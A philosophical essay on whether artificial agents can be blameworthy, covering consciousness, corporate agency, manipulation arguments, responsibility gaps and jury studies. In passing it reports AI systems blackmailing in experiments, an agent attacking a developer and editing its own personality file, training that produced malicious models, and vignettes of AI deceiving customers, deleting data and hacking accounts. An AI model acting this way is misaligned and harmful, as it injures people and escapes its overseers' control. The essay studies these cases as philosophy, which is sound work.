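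Moral concepts are harder, because a moral agent needs the concept of pain, and having that concept may require having felt pain. Semler separates the first-person concept of pain, which depends on feeling it, from the third-person concept used to think about other people's pain. The robot could know that people in pain want the pain to stop, that pain changes how they act, and that causing it is bad. She thinks this is enough for the robot to know its obligations. But it would have to combine its concepts in new ways rather than rely on stock phrases. If it can think that dogs are cute and cats are scary, it should also be able to think that cats are cute and dogs are scary. It would also have to tell moral rules from conventions, a distinction Blair tested in prisoners.

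The philosopher Raffaele Rodogno objects that nobody can fully grasp what "wrong" means without having felt moral emotions. He imagines a blind woman with a device that identifies the light frequency of whatever she touches. She can tell which things are red but misses the connections between colours and moods, which depend on how colours look. Semler replies that the woman can still learn that blue calms people, and even find out why. It would be odd to say she has no concept of red at all.

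Responsiveness to moral reasons has three parts on this account. In the warehouse example, the program must first notice that a worker in the aisle could get hurt. Second, it must treat this as a reason against driving through, not merely record it. Third, it must be able to change its route for that reason, and to choose differently if the reasons were different, for example if the only other route endangered two people. Semler thinks that sensors and descriptions could give a machine the information that humans often get through sympathy.

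Véliz thinks an agent can respond to a reason only if it feels the reason's pull. Semler grants that feelings help people notice suffering and act quickly. But people also make moral decisions when they feel nothing in particular, and fear and self-interest often lead them astray. If we learned that no feelings had influenced a woman's long series of careful moral decisions, we would not conclude that she had failed to respond to reasons.

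The last capacity is moral understanding, which means knowing why an act is wrong and not merely that it is. Semler adopts the philosopher Alison Hills's list of what this involves: following someone else's explanation, giving one's own, and working out what to think about similar cases. These are all reasoning abilities. Semler also argues that a moral agent must be able to represent what another person feels but doesn't have to share the feeling.

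Semler answers the objection that only those who have felt pain understand it by arguing that people often understand harms they have never experienced. People who have felt only ordinary sadness can understand that depression is harmful without knowing what it is like, and people who have never been refugees can see why being one matters morally. Nobody can imagine what suffering is like for an octopus, yet people understand why it is wrong to make one suffer. She concedes that the people in her examples are conscious, and that no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness.

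The octopus example may support Véliz's view more than Semler's. We do not know what an octopus's suffering is like, but we probably learned what is bad about suffering from our own. A being that had never felt anything would have to take it on trust that suffering is bad. It might know that pain is bad the way a man deaf from birth can know that a symphony is beautiful. He can explain how the piece is built, predict which passages will move an audience, and apply this knowledge to a new score. But he seems not to understand something about its beauty. Semler can accept this and still say that he knows enough to see why it would be wrong to burn the only copy of the score. Similarly, her robot might know enough about pain to see why it should not cause any.

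How much this gap matters depends on how much understanding blame requires. If Nelkin is right that a wrongdoer must be able to grasp the moral reason against what he does, a robot that takes the badness of pain on trust may not be blameworthy. The robot may need less understanding than Semler tries to give it if Talbert is right that a psychopath can show contempt for his victim without grasping any moral reason. But Talbert's psychopath knows what pain feels like, so his case does not settle whether a being that has never felt pain can show contempt by ignoring it.

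### Would such an agent care?

Semler considers the objection that an agent without feelings would have no motivation to act morally. Véliz, for example, follows Hume in thinking that beliefs alone do not move anyone to act morally. She argues that a being that does not feel cannot value anything, and that its "values" would just be items on a list, perhaps ranked by a number. Semler replies that people sometimes help others because it is right or for the others' sake, not for pleasure. An unconscious agent could also want others to do well. It might even have fewer selfish desires than a human, since satisfying them would bring it no pleasure.

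This reply works against anyone who thinks that people act only for pleasure, but Véliz need not think so. She can say that a man who visits a sick friend for the friend's sake must still feel something for him. Semler gives a better answer in her discussion of action. Many philosophers who follow Hume now define a desire by its role in combining with beliefs to produce action. If they are right, Hume's point shows that a moral agent needs desires, but not that it needs feelings.

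It is unclear whether wanting someone to be well, in this thin sense, amounts to caring about him. Shoemaker thinks a being that cannot feel cannot care. Since he bases attributability on an agent's cares, his theory seems to rule out even this form of responsibility for an unconscious agent. Semler recognises that her conclusion conflicts with theories that make emotions central to responsibility.

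She also answers the objection that her robot only resembles a moral agent. She asks why only conscious intentional acts should count, and warns that if only those count, much of what ordinary people do absent-mindedly will not count either. The warning fails because the requirement is that a moral agent be a conscious being, not that it be conscious of each act, a distinction she draws herself at the start of her paper. A defender can say that a driver who brakes without thinking is a moral agent because she is a conscious being, even though she was not conscious of braking.

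Semler adds that she has at least shifted the burden of proof, because those who insist on consciousness must now say what the robot lacks. That is a fair demand, but Véliz does name something, an understanding of suffering. Both writers discuss a zombie that injures someone. In Semler's version, the zombie explains why the injury was wrong and offers compensation, and she sees no reason to deny that it is responsible. She makes a good case that the usual criteria for moral agency do not include experience, but it is less clear that a being without experience could meet all of them.

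### Companies as agents without experiences

People already hold companies responsible, though companies apparently have no experiences. When the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel in 1987, almost two hundred people died. An inquiry found the ferry company sloppy at every level, but no individual's legal responsibility seemed to match the harm. List argues that in such cases the company itself can be responsible. On his account, an agent is fit to bear responsibility if it can make moral judgements about its options and respond to them, has the information it needs, and controls what it does. Companies can meet these conditions through their procedures, ethics committees and compliance departments.

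He says explicitly that consciousness is not one of his conditions. He also avoids the mistake of holding a company responsible merely because someone ought to be, which would be no more justified than holding a hurricane responsible for the same reason.

An obvious reply is that companies consist of conscious people. When an ethics committee discusses a risk, its members know what fear and pain are, and any understanding the company seems to have may only be theirs. List answers that what matters is whether the company as a whole responds to reasons, however it does so. He also cites formal results on group decisions and notes that a group can hold a view none of its members shares. Suppose a ferry company's rule is to sail if the weather is fit, the crew is rested and the doors are sound. Its three directors vote on each condition separately.

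| | Weather fit? | Crew rested? | Doors sound? | Should the ferry sail? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First director | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Second director | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Third director | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Company | Yes (2 to 1) | Yes (2 to 1) | Yes (2 to 1) | Yes, by its rule |

A company can send a ferry out even though every director thinks it should stay in port. The judgement that the ferry may sail then belongs to the company and not to any conscious mind. But that judgement results from the votes of conscious people, who know what it is like to fear drowning.

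A better test is to replace the directors one at a time with programs that judge and vote exactly as they did. List's conditions would still seem to hold after the last director had left. Anyone who thinks the company would then be a dangerous machine rather than a responsible agent must think its members' consciousness mattered all along. So companies are good evidence that a responsible agent need not have experiences of its own, but poor evidence that a responsible agent could have no conscious members. Semler recognises that companies contain conscious people and does not base her argument on companies.

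Companies are also relevant to the argument from punishment, because courts can fine a company or take away its licence even though it cannot suffer. A sceptic can reply that a fine is a punishment only because it hurts owners and employees.

### Changing the criteria

Floridi's broad sense of "moral agent" avoids much of this dispute. In 2004 he and J. W. Sanders proposed a "mind-less morality", in which an agent is accountable for any good or evil it is the source of, but responsible only if it also has the right intentional states. This sense of "accountable" is much weaker than Watson's and Shoemaker's, and even the original warehouse program could meet it for the worker's crushed leg.

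Véliz objects that calling something a moral agent already implies that we can evaluate it as responsible. Floridi and Sanders's definition may still help in deciding which machine to repair or switch off, but they could agree with Himma on every fact about the program, including that resenting it is pointless. Semler's claim is bolder, because she keeps the demanding criteria and argues that an unconscious being could meet them.

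Behdadi argues in *Moral Patiency Partially Grounds Moral Agency* that if something is a moral patient, others have some reason to ascribe moral agency to it. People can see a patient as something to care for, or as someone who might address them and make claims on them. When they see it only in the first way, they tend to miss facts that the second would help them notice. For example, white abolitionists in the United States often presented slaves as objects of pity, whereas Black abolitionists demanded respect. Behdadi concludes that we should see every moral patient as someone who makes claims, even if we have to imagine what it would say, as parents may do when they ask what their baby will later think of a decision.

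If only conscious beings are moral patients, this gives the conscious warehouse agent a kind of standing that its unconscious counterpart lacks. But it does not make the agent blameworthy. Behdadi says that seeing a being as a source of moral claims does not commit us to treating it as a target of them. The argument also concerns how an attitude improves the people who adopt it, and that improvement is not evidence that the being has the abilities of a moral agent.

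Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, rejects the assumption that responsibility depends on what a system is like inside. To make a commitment, a speaker must have a place in a practice in which others can challenge it, sanction it and withdraw its entitlements. Language models produce sentences but have no such place. Only people treat one another as bound by what is said. Fenoglio thinks greater capability would not change this, though future institutions might.

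This explains why a chatbot's promise seems empty even when it sounds sincere. But it makes responsibility depend too much on what others are willing to recognise. Although the aliens who burn the valley share no practice with humans, that hardly shows they are blameless. Slaves who demanded respect were already owed it, whether or not their owners agreed, because they had the abilities that made their exclusion wrong. If standing depends on abilities, we still need to know whether consciousness is one of them.

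### When nobody knows whether an agent is conscious

Whether blame requires consciousness makes no difference for an agent as simple as the original warehouse program. If it had experiences but no further understanding, it would only be more like the cat. In her doctoral thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency*, submitted in January 2025, Semler argues that existing AI systems are not moral agents for reasons unrelated to consciousness: they lack mental states, do not respond to moral reasons and do not understand them. The thesis predates the blackmail experiments and the attacks on real developers, which are at least some evidence that newer systems use harmful acts as means to an end.

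Consciousness matters for an agent that has all the other abilities, but it may be very hard to establish. List assumed in 2021 that consciousness occurs only in systems that integrate information with massive internal feedback, as the mammalian cortex does, and concluded that conventional computers are not conscious. Véliz suspects that consciousness may require a living body, with a heart that beats faster and skin that forms goose bumps. A computer with an architecture modelled on the brain might satisfy List's condition but not hers, and both conditions can be disputed.

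Someone who is unsure can still reason about the question. Let q be the probability that an agent has all the abilities that Semler describes, r the probability that blame also requires consciousness, and c the probability that the agent is conscious. If these are independent, and nothing else is needed for blame, the probability that the agent can be blameworthy is

P = q × (1 − r × (1 − c))

Suppose q is 0.9, r is 0.5 and c is 0.2. Then P is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. If Véliz is certainly right, r is 1 and P falls to 0.18, while if Semler is certainly right, r is 0 and P is 0.9 whatever the value of c. For a system that probably lacks the other abilities, with q at 0.1, P is only 0.06, and proof that the system was conscious would raise it only to 0.1. It is therefore more useful to find out what such a system understands than whether it is conscious.

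The numbers are invented, and intuitions about r may be unreliable because every moral agent we know is human. Semler tries to correct for this by imagining an alien called TJ, who talks and acts much as people do but whose inner workings scientists cannot yet explain. The aliens in the valley raise the same issue. Survivors would probably condemn them without waiting for proof that they have experiences. This could mean that people do not accept the consciousness requirement, or that they assume creatures that argue and keep promises are conscious.

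Uncertainty about whether an artificial agent is conscious matters more for punishment than for blame. If the agent feels nothing, punishing it achieves nothing as retribution. If it can suffer but does not understand what it did wrong, punishment hurts a being that is not to blame. Compensating victims does not require knowing whether the agent is conscious. List proposes that regulators allow autonomous systems to make high-stakes decisions only if the systems, or people who legally answer for them, are fit to bear responsibility. The warehouse's owners could then have to compensate the injured man whether or not their program feels anything.

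## Can an agent be to blame for what it was made or trained to do?

Suppose the conscious warehouse agent has every capacity that blame could require. It knows what an injury would mean to the worker, sees the moral reason to slow down, and sends the forklift down the aisle anyway. It could still plead that its engineers trained it to care more about speed than about people, and that it never chose to. If this is a good excuse, no machine will ever be blameworthy, however advanced, since every machine gets its values from someone else.

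### Professor Plum and Ernie

The excuse resembles an argument from the debate about free will. In a deterministic universe, the past and the laws of nature leave only one possible future. Compatibilists think people can be morally responsible in such a universe, and incompatibilists deny it. The *Précis of Derk Pereboom’s Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life* summarises four cases that Pereboom uses to argue for incompatibilism. In all of them, Professor Plum kills someone called White for selfish reasons. He has no irresistible desire to do it and can generally adjust his behaviour to moral reasons.

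In Case 1, neuroscientists press a button just before Plum starts to deliberate. This makes his reasoning strongly egoistic and leads him to kill White, which he would not otherwise have done. In Case 2, they program him at the beginning of his life, with the same result decades later. In Case 3, Plum's community instead trains him to reason egoistically before he is able to resist. In Case 4, he has a normal upbringing in a deterministic universe, and ordinary causes lead him to the same reasoning and the same murder.

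Pereboom expects most people to agree that Plum is not responsible when the neuroscientists press the button. He then argues that no difference between one case and the next could make Plum responsible. It seems irrelevant whether the scientists intervene a few seconds or forty years before the murder. It also seems irrelevant whether anyone intends the result, because Plum would be no more responsible if a machine that arose by chance had altered his brain. Pereboom concludes that the ordinary Plum of Case 4 is not responsible either. He thinks the best explanation is that causes beyond Plum's control determine his decision in every case.

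Pereboom denies only that Plum deserves blame simply for knowingly doing wrong. He still thinks it makes sense to ask wrongdoers why they acted as they did, so that they recognise a bad disposition and try to change it. A machine could be responsible in this forward-looking sense if such questions could change how it behaves.

Alfred Mele's zygote case is closer to the making of a machine. As De Marco and Cyr describe it in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1* (2024), a goddess, Diana, wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She knows the exact state of her deterministic universe and all its laws, so she can work out which zygote will grow into a man whose action brings about the event. She creates that zygote in a woman, Mary. Thirty years later, Mary's son, Ernie, performs the action as Diana planned.

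The argument's two premises are that Ernie is not responsible for what he does, and that he does not differ in any relevant way from a person in a deterministic universe whose zygote formed in the usual way. If both are true, nobody in a deterministic universe is responsible for anything.

Adding some randomness to how a manipulated agent decides doesn't seem to make it more responsible. De Marco and Cyr discuss cases in which a manipulated killer might, by chance, have fainted instead of deciding to kill, and he seems no more responsible than he would be without that chance. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, but this alone does not make them any more responsible for the result.

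### Robots with installed values

The philosophers Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä apply Mele's ideas to machines in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019). They had already set out the argument in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (2016), where they grant that engineers might one day build a robot with consciousness, emotions and the ability to reflect on its values. They argue that it might still not be responsible, because of how it acquired these features.

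They rely on Mele's example of two philosophers. Ann works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys almost all of it. Beth is just as talented, but she has thought carefully for years about what matters to her and values many other things more than work. Their dean secretly hires brainwashers to replace Beth's values with Ann's. Beth then works as hard as Ann does, loves it, and approves of her new life whenever she reflects on it. Mele thinks that Ann is autonomous and Beth is not, even though their minds are now alike in every relevant way.

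Mele calls a value compelled if the agent's own psychology stops her from doing anything that would enable her to shed it, and she did not arrange this herself. He says the same of such values in a being that a devil created with them. Hakli and Mäkelä think robots are in this position. Without an objective, such as a reward function, a robot would do nothing, not even learn. It may learn to behave in ways that surprise its designers, but they chose the objective that guided its learning, and it cannot get rid of that objective.

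Hakli and Mäkelä contrast the robot with the son of a tyrannical soldier, who adopts his father's values and becomes a mercenary. After a few years of killing, he grows uncomfortable, gives up almost everything he believed in and becomes a peace activist. They doubt that a robot could do this.

The contrast is less sharp than it seems. The son rejected his father's values because killing had begun to trouble him, and he presumably never chose to be the kind of person it troubles. People revise some values in light of others, and a few of those others, such as love for one's children, may be as hard to give up as a reward function. But if a father frames an innocent man to protect his daughter, his inability to stop loving her does not excuse him.

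Hakli and Mäkelä could reply that a robot's fixed objective controls everything it does, whereas a father's love competes with his other concerns. This is true of the original warehouse program, whose only goal is speed, but less clearly true of a language model. Developers use rewards to adjust the model's weights, but the finished model need not pursue the reward or even represent it. Training may leave it with many dispositions that conflict, as a person's do.

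### Does it matter where values come from?

Harry Frankfurt holds that how freely someone acts does not depend on what made him the way he is. On his view, Plum can be responsible even in the case with the button, and so can a robot with the right kind of mind.

Most people find it hard to accept that Plum is to blame. Some philosophers suspect that the neuroscientists are so obviously to blame that we wrongly infer that Plum is not. De Marco and Cyr describe a case with no manipulators. A freak electromagnetic storm passes over the house of a sweet-natured woman called Natalie and changes her values while she sleeps. She wakes up, deliberates, and kills her neighbour. If people hesitate to blame Natalie, it can't be because someone else's guilt distracts them.

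Michael McKenna reverses Pereboom's argument by starting with the ordinary Plum. He says that an open-minded person has no decisive reason to deny that this Plum is responsible, so she should leave the question open. If no difference between the cases matters, she should also leave it open when the neuroscientists press the button. Pereboom replies that a truly open-minded person would let the button case influence what she thinks about the ordinary one.

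Whoever is right, Pereboom's argument cannot show that machines have an excuse humans lack. Upbringing and evolution also give people values they did not choose, and Pereboom concludes that nobody deserves blame in his sense. Anyone who wants to excuse the trained machine and still blame the mercenary must find a relevant difference between them.

McKenna has suggested that a manipulated person may be fully responsible for what he does afterwards, but responsible for fewer things overall than someone who shaped his own character. Mele describes a killer called Chuck who, when he was younger, deliberately got rid of his reservations about cruelty. Chuck is to blame for his murders and also for making himself a man who commits them. A machine that never helped form its own character could be to blame only for what it does.

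Installed values are a better defence against accountability than against attributability. Ernie's character is the only one he has ever had, so if he acts cruelly, his act shows what he is like. Levy would likewise say that the officer from the Hitler Youth, whose upbringing resembles Plum's in Case 3, is a bad man whether or not he is to blame. By contrast, on the morning after Beth's brainwashing, her friends could reasonably say that her behaviour isn't like her.

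### Which histories excuse?

Many compatibilists think that a history excuses someone only if it bypassed her ability to assess and control her own values. Beth had this ability, but the brainwashers bypassed it. Ann's parents and teachers may have influenced her just as much, but she could increasingly question what they taught her. This principle also excuses Natalie, because the storm bypassed her judgement as completely as the brainwashers bypassed Beth's. But it does not excuse Ernie, because Diana finished her work before he had any abilities that she could bypass.

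Other philosophers think Diana's plan is what excuses Ernie. This principle doesn't cover Natalie, because a storm has no plans. Xiaofei Liu argues that cases like hers nevertheless favour views that focus on the manipulator. In *Manipulation, machine induction, and bypassing*, De Marco replies that such cases give defenders of the bypassing view no reason to change their minds.

Three cases can help test these principles. A company trains a language model to sell investments, and the model deceives a customer out of his savings. A woman's parents had a clinic edit her genes before birth to make her ruthless in business, and at thirty she ruins her partner. An alien whose species evolved to care only about its own kind helps burn the inhabited valley. In these cases, all three agents have every other capacity that blame requires.

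| An agent has an excuse if... | Language model | Woman with edited genes | Alien |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causes beyond its control determine what it does (Pereboom) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Another agent designed its values | Yes | Yes, at least in part | No |
| Its values bypassed abilities it already had | Only if later training replaced its values | No | No |
| It cannot shed its values (Mele) | Probably | Only if she cannot change | Only if it cannot change |

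Frankfurt would reject all four principles and could blame all three beings. Only the principle about design separates the alien from the other two simply because of its origin, but it does so for a poor reason. Suppose the woman has a sister who is equally ruthless because a chance mutation gave her the same gene. The sisters grew up together, had the same opportunities to reconsider, and committed the same fraud. It would be odd to blame only the sister with the mutation. The edited sister may have a complaint against her parents, but that doesn't give her victim a reason to think better of her.

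The bypassing principle implies that two language models could behave in the same way and deserve different verdicts because their developers introduced the behaviour at different stages. A model's original training resembles Ernie's creation, because no earlier mind existed that could have assessed the new values. Later training may be more like what happened to Beth. If a model could already reflect on its values when researchers trained it to write insecure code, they bypassed that ability, and the model has an excuse for its later malice. If it could not, the training was still part of its creation and gives it no such excuse. Morally enhancing an adult without her consent would also resemble Beth's case.

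Mele's principle comes closest to what matters if we read it as being about how much opportunity the agent had, given its abilities, to examine and change its values. On this reading, we don't sort agents by their origin. The woman has had thirty years of other people's reactions to learn from. The aliens argue with one another, so they may be able to argue about humans. A language model with fixed weights can change its mind during a conversation, but it usually loses the change when the conversation ends. The agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh could edit its own personality file, which is a crude way to revise one's values. The values already in the file would have guided its edits, but humans are also guided by their existing values when they try to improve themselves.

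Current models therefore have a better excuse than the woman or the alien, because they can do so little about what their makers gave them. This excuse would weaken if developers built models that could revise their values over time.

### Does blaming a machine excuse its makers?

Andreas Matthias introduced the idea of a responsibility gap in 2004. Traditionally, people are held responsible for something only if they controlled it and knew what they were doing. When a learning system makes the decisions, its designers, owners and users do not control each decision and often cannot predict it. Holding them responsible as a group doesn't help if none of them has the necessary knowledge. If the machine is not a moral agent either, it seems that nobody is responsible for the harm it does. Hakli and Mäkelä (2019) also reject the suggestion that the machine could share responsibility as a member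 of a team with humans, arguing that it cannot be even partly responsible if it cannot be a moral agent.

The gap is probably smaller than this argument suggests. The warehouse's engineers could not have predicted that their program would injure this worker on this day, but they knew that forklifts injure people and could have tested what the program does when someone stands still. Someone who lets a vicious dog loose in a playground is to blame even though he cannot know which child it will bite.

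Porter (2021) therefore concentrates on unforeseen harms, which are the difficult cases for the common-sense view that humans are responsible. If nobody could reasonably have foreseen that kind of harm, and releasing the machine was reasonable, there may be no one to blame, as with a hurricane.

If machines can be to blame, the gap closes. Their makers need not escape blame, as Véliz worries they will, because there is no fixed amount of blame to divide. When a woman hires a willing killer, neither is less to blame because the other is also to blame. Likewise, engineers who knowingly train an agent to disregard injuries are fully to blame for the result, even if the agent understands what it is doing and is also to blame. Engineers who took every reasonable precaution are less to blame because of those precautions, whether or not the agent is guilty.

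The makers may, however, lose the right to blame the machine. Patrick Todd imagines that God creates a deterministic universe knowing that Ernie will kill Jones. It seems wrong for God to blame Ernie, and Todd thinks the best explanation is that Ernie is not blameworthy. De Marco and Cyr report Matt King's objection that it is especially wrong for God to blame Ernie. Ernie's innocence cannot explain this, because it would count equally against blame from anyone else. A better explanation is that God was involved in the murder. Similarly, a company that trained its model to deceive customers is in no position to condemn the model, although a customer may be.

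Compensation, unlike blame, has to sum to a fixed total. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain how American law can still hold several parties liable for the same loss. Suppose a victim loses $100,000 and a jury finds her 1% at fault, one defendant 1% and another 98%. Under joint and several liability, she can recover $99,000 from either defendant, but not from both. An employer is also liable for an employee's share of the fault. In a Pennsylvania case, a jury assigned 19% of the fault to an employee and 45% to the employer, and the court added the two shares. The total of 64% exceeded the 60% threshold at which joint and several liability applies in Pennsylvania, so the victim could recover all the damages due from the employer alone. If courts treated AI systems like employees, a company could not reduce what it owes by arguing that its system acted autonomously.

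### How people assign blame when an AI is involved

Nguyen and colleagues also ran an experiment, published in November 2026, on how people reassign an AI system's share of the blame when the law does not allow it to carry any. They recruited 199 people in the United States as mock jurors. Each judged two of four accidents involving AI: a fake kidnapping, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and a loss of business data. The participants first divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI. The researchers then told them that an AI is not a legal person and cannot be at fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three.

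Of the 190 participants who passed the comprehension checks for both accidents, 69 (36%) assigned some fault to the AI at least once. They did so in 97 of 389 judgements. One participant gave the AI 65% of the fault for deleting the data without asking, and said that the company deserved no separate blame because it wasn't directly involved. Others gave the AI some of the fault but noted that it could do only what the company allowed.

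Three participants who first divided fault for the leaked manuscript the same way show what could happen when the AI was no longer an option.

| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| One moved the AI's share to the company | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| One increased everyone's share in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| One moved fault to the victim and the user | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

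In 71 of the 97 judgements (73%), the share of blame given to the victim, the user or both went up. Much of this increase could be simple rescaling, as in the third row of the table. But in 26 of the 95 judgements that the researchers could check for this (27%), the victim or the user got more blame than rescaling would explain. So when people blame an AI and then learn that it cannot be at fault, they do not reliably transfer the blame to the company behind it.

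The participants rarely adjusted their findings to get the victim more money. In a final stage, the researchers explained how the percentages of fault would affect compensation. Some participants learned of rules with a threshold, at which a small change in fault can make a large difference to what the victim receives. Only 10 of their 258 judgements crossed the threshold, compared with 3 of 131 in the control group.

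Blaming the AI also had little to do with thinking that AI systems have minds. It correlated only weakly, if at all, with how much participants thought the AI systems they use could plan and control themselves (0.12) or feel pain and pleasure (0.11). Perhaps participants used "fault" to mean little more than a malfunction. The results describe how people shift blame but do not establish who deserves it.

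The experiment also forced the shares to add up to 100%, so no participant could say that the AI and the company were both fully to blame. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) used a separate scale from 0 to 100 for each party. In its story, a user asks an AI to make money and it hacks into bank accounts. When the AI chose this method itself, participants gave it an average blame score of 73.7 and the user 49.7. When the user had told it to hack the accounts, the AI's score fell to 47.4 and the user's rose to 86.7, so following orders reduced the AI's blame but did not remove it.

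In a further experiment, Carro and Lagnado added the AI's developer to the story. Participants rated the developer as an important cause of the harm. Including the developer lowered their ratings of the user as a cause, but not their ratings of the AI.

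## Are enhanced humans more responsible for the harm they do?

The financier with the implant cannot claim that she didn't know what she was doing to her rival. People excuse young children and people with dementia partly because they cannot foresee, remember or weigh things as well as most adults. If reduced capacity makes someone less responsible, enhanced capacity might make the financier more to blame than an unenhanced person who ruined someone in the same way.

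The philosopher Nicole Vincent calls the idea that responsibility depends on mental capacity "capacitarian". *Cognitive Enhancement and Increased Responsibility* (Vincent, 2009) gives some reasons to think the idea still holds when capacity exceeds the normal range. Adults tell a precocious child who lets them down that they expected more of her. People acquire new responsibilities as they become better trained. Stephen Morse has argued that someone with hypomania, a mild form of mania, may at some stages think more clearly than other people and so be "hyper responsible".

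The child is weak evidence, because adults expect of her only what they would expect of someone a little older. Training is better evidence, but trained people usually also take on a job, which could explain their new responsibilities. In *Cognitive Enhancement, Hyperagency, and Responsibility Explosion*, Gordon (2024) discusses a case of Vanessa Carbonell's that avoids this problem. A man collapses on a railway platform, and the only bystander doesn't know how to resuscitate him. She happens to take a resuscitation course that day, and on her way home another man collapses. She now has a duty to try to resuscitate him, although her job has nothing to do with it. An app that times the chest compressions would plausibly make the same difference, so it doesn't seem to matter whether a capacity comes from a class or from technology.

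### The surgeon and the drug

Vincent's main example in *Cognitive Enhancement and Responsibility* (2011) is a long, risky operation. Most surgeons succeed about 30% of the time, and a few with exceptional concentration succeed about 50%. A drug with no bad side effects would raise an average surgeon's success rate to around 50%. In the example, an average surgeon declines the drug for no good reason, and the operation fails.

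By Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure, the surgeon who declined the drug is blameworthy to a degree of about 0.20, because declining raised the probability of failure from 0.50 to 0.70 and taking the drug would have been almost no burden to her. A gifted surgeon who lets her mind wander, and so operates no better than average, gets the same score. This seems right, because both gave their patients a worse chance than they easily could have, and it makes little difference whether a surgeon could have improved that chance by concentrating or by taking a drug.

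It would still be hard to prove that the first surgeon caused the failure. About 70 of every 100 such operations fail without the drug, and about 50 fail with it. If the drug never turns a success into a failure, it would prevent 20 of the 70 failures, or about 29%. This operation would therefore probably have failed anyway, which matters in a civil court, where the test is what is more likely than not. According to *neurolaw newsletter 5*, Imogen Goold and Hannah Maslen have written about such problems of proof when tired surgeons do not take modafinil, a drug that promotes wakefulness. It is easier to establish that the first surgeon is to blame, because she took an unjustified risk with the patient however the operation turned out.

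All this assumes that she ought to have taken the drug. Santoni de Sio, Faulmüller and Vincent (2014), in *How cognitive enhancement can change our duties*, think that surgeons and pilots could one day have such a duty. The drug would have to be safe and effective, and they have in mind emergencies when the surgeon can't nap or hand over to a colleague. They point out that surgeons had no duty to disinfect their hands with carbolic acid until its benefits became clear. Society already expects drivers with epilepsy to take medication that acts on the brain, and the legal reason is the danger to others. But a driver who dislikes the medication can stop driving. The comparison therefore supports a duty to take the drug or let someone else operate, which means the surgeon has to take it only if nobody else is available.

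Existing drugs do not clearly meet these conditions. Goold and Maslen concluded that surgeons in England and Wales had no legal duty to take them, because of doubts about the drugs' benefits and side effects. However, Santoni de Sio and his co-authors cite guidance in which the health authority in Queensland, Australia, suggested that tired surgeons could take up to 400 mg of caffeine, or five to six cups of coffee. The authority preferred caffeine to modafinil only because caffeine was cheaper and easier to get.

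Suppose instead that the surgeon takes the drug. If she does everything right and the operation still fails, she is not to blame, since it fails half the time even for the best surgeons. If she misses a bleeding vessel in the ninth hour, she can plead exhaustion only if the drug failed to keep her alert. The drug may also give her new duties. If she begins to notice other surgeons' mistakes that nobody else can see, she ought to speak up.

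Often enhancement does neither of these things. A surgeon who murders a patient for his money would be fully to blame even without any drug, because it takes only ordinary attention to know that you are committing murder. Similarly, an ordinary person who slowly ruined a rival and enjoyed it would have no excuse, so the financier's implant does not make her more to blame for doing that, but it does make her to blame for more of the consequences. If the rival's collapse bankrupts one of his suppliers six years later, she cannot say, as an ordinary financier could, that she had no way of knowing. Whether her insight also makes her cruelty worse in itself is a separate question.

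### A threshold or a scale?

*Criminal Responsibility and Neuroscience* argues, against Vincent's later work, that criminal responsibility is a threshold and not a scale. A defendant either meets the criteria or does not, and meeting them by a wide margin does not make him guiltier. Vincent replies that enhancement could raise the threshold. The article answers that if most people had implants, courts would expect more of a reasonable person, but this would be the new normal and nobody would be hyper-responsible. If courts instead judged each person by her own abilities, they would need many standards in place of one, which would threaten equality before the law. People would also need regular tests to know in advance which standard applied to them.

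These are good reasons for courts to keep a common standard, but friends and colleagues don't need one when they blame someone. They can consider what that particular person was able to do. The article also suggests that ministers and military commanders bear a heavier responsibility because of their authority, not their abilities. That is probably true of ministers, but it doesn't apply to the bystander on the platform, who has no authority over anyone.

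Being a responsible agent seems to require only passing a threshold. But how much blame someone deserves for a particular act depends on what she knew and how easily she could have acted better, and enhancement can affect both.

In *With cognitive enhancement comes great responsibility?*, Maslen, Santoni de Sio and Faber distinguish a responsibility to enhance oneself from the greater responsibility one might have afterwards. According to Gordon, preliminary research by Maslen and her colleagues found that people accept that the responsibility of children and dementia patients depends on their capacities, but see no obvious link between taking enhancers and having more responsibility. Perhaps they think that abilities produced by a drug don't really belong to the person. But a driver who hits a cyclist can't excuse himself by saying he saw her only because he was wearing glasses.

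Gordon mainly argues against Michael Sandel's worry that enhancement would cause an "explosion" of responsibilities and so make people's lives worse. She thinks his argument fails. Even if it succeeded, it would give people a reason not to enhance themselves, and those who enhanced themselves anyway would still have the responsibilities.

The link between capacity and blame is most doubtful when the capacity is conscience. Suppose two managers of care homes reduce the night staff to save money, and in each home a resident dies. One manager signed the order without thinking about the residents at all, and he lost no sleep over it. The other had taken a drug that deepened her sympathy, and she lay awake for a week before signing. She saw more clearly what was wrong with the decision, so she had less of an excuse. But it would be strange to conclude that she is much more to blame than he is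 just because she cared more. Her reluctance shows some regard for the residents, which he lacked. He is therefore more to blame according to theories that base blame on quality of will, whereas a purely capacitarian view implies that she is. Both considerations seem relevant, so improving someone's conscience need not make her more blameworthy overall when she does wrong.

### Too wise to sin

Greater capacity might also affect how likely people are to do wrong. In an appendix to his *Universal Natural History and Theory of the Heavens* (1755), Immanuel Kant suggested that the inhabitants of some other planets could be too wise to do wrong. He thought that planets further from the sun consist of lighter matter, and that beings with lighter and more elastic bodies think faster and more clearly. The inhabitants of Saturn might therefore regard Newton as humans regard an ape. Kant thought that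 human bodies are so coarse that clear thinking is exhausting, which leaves people at the mercy of their passions and leads to vice as well as error.

Kant then asks whether the capacity to sin belongs to "a certain middle position between wisdom and irrationality". The inhabitants of the distant planets may be too wise to sin, while those closest to the sun may have too little intellect to be responsible for what they do. Only Earth and perhaps Mars would fall in the dangerous middle. Kant presents this as conjecture and leaves it to readers who are more comfortable than he is with unprovable claims.

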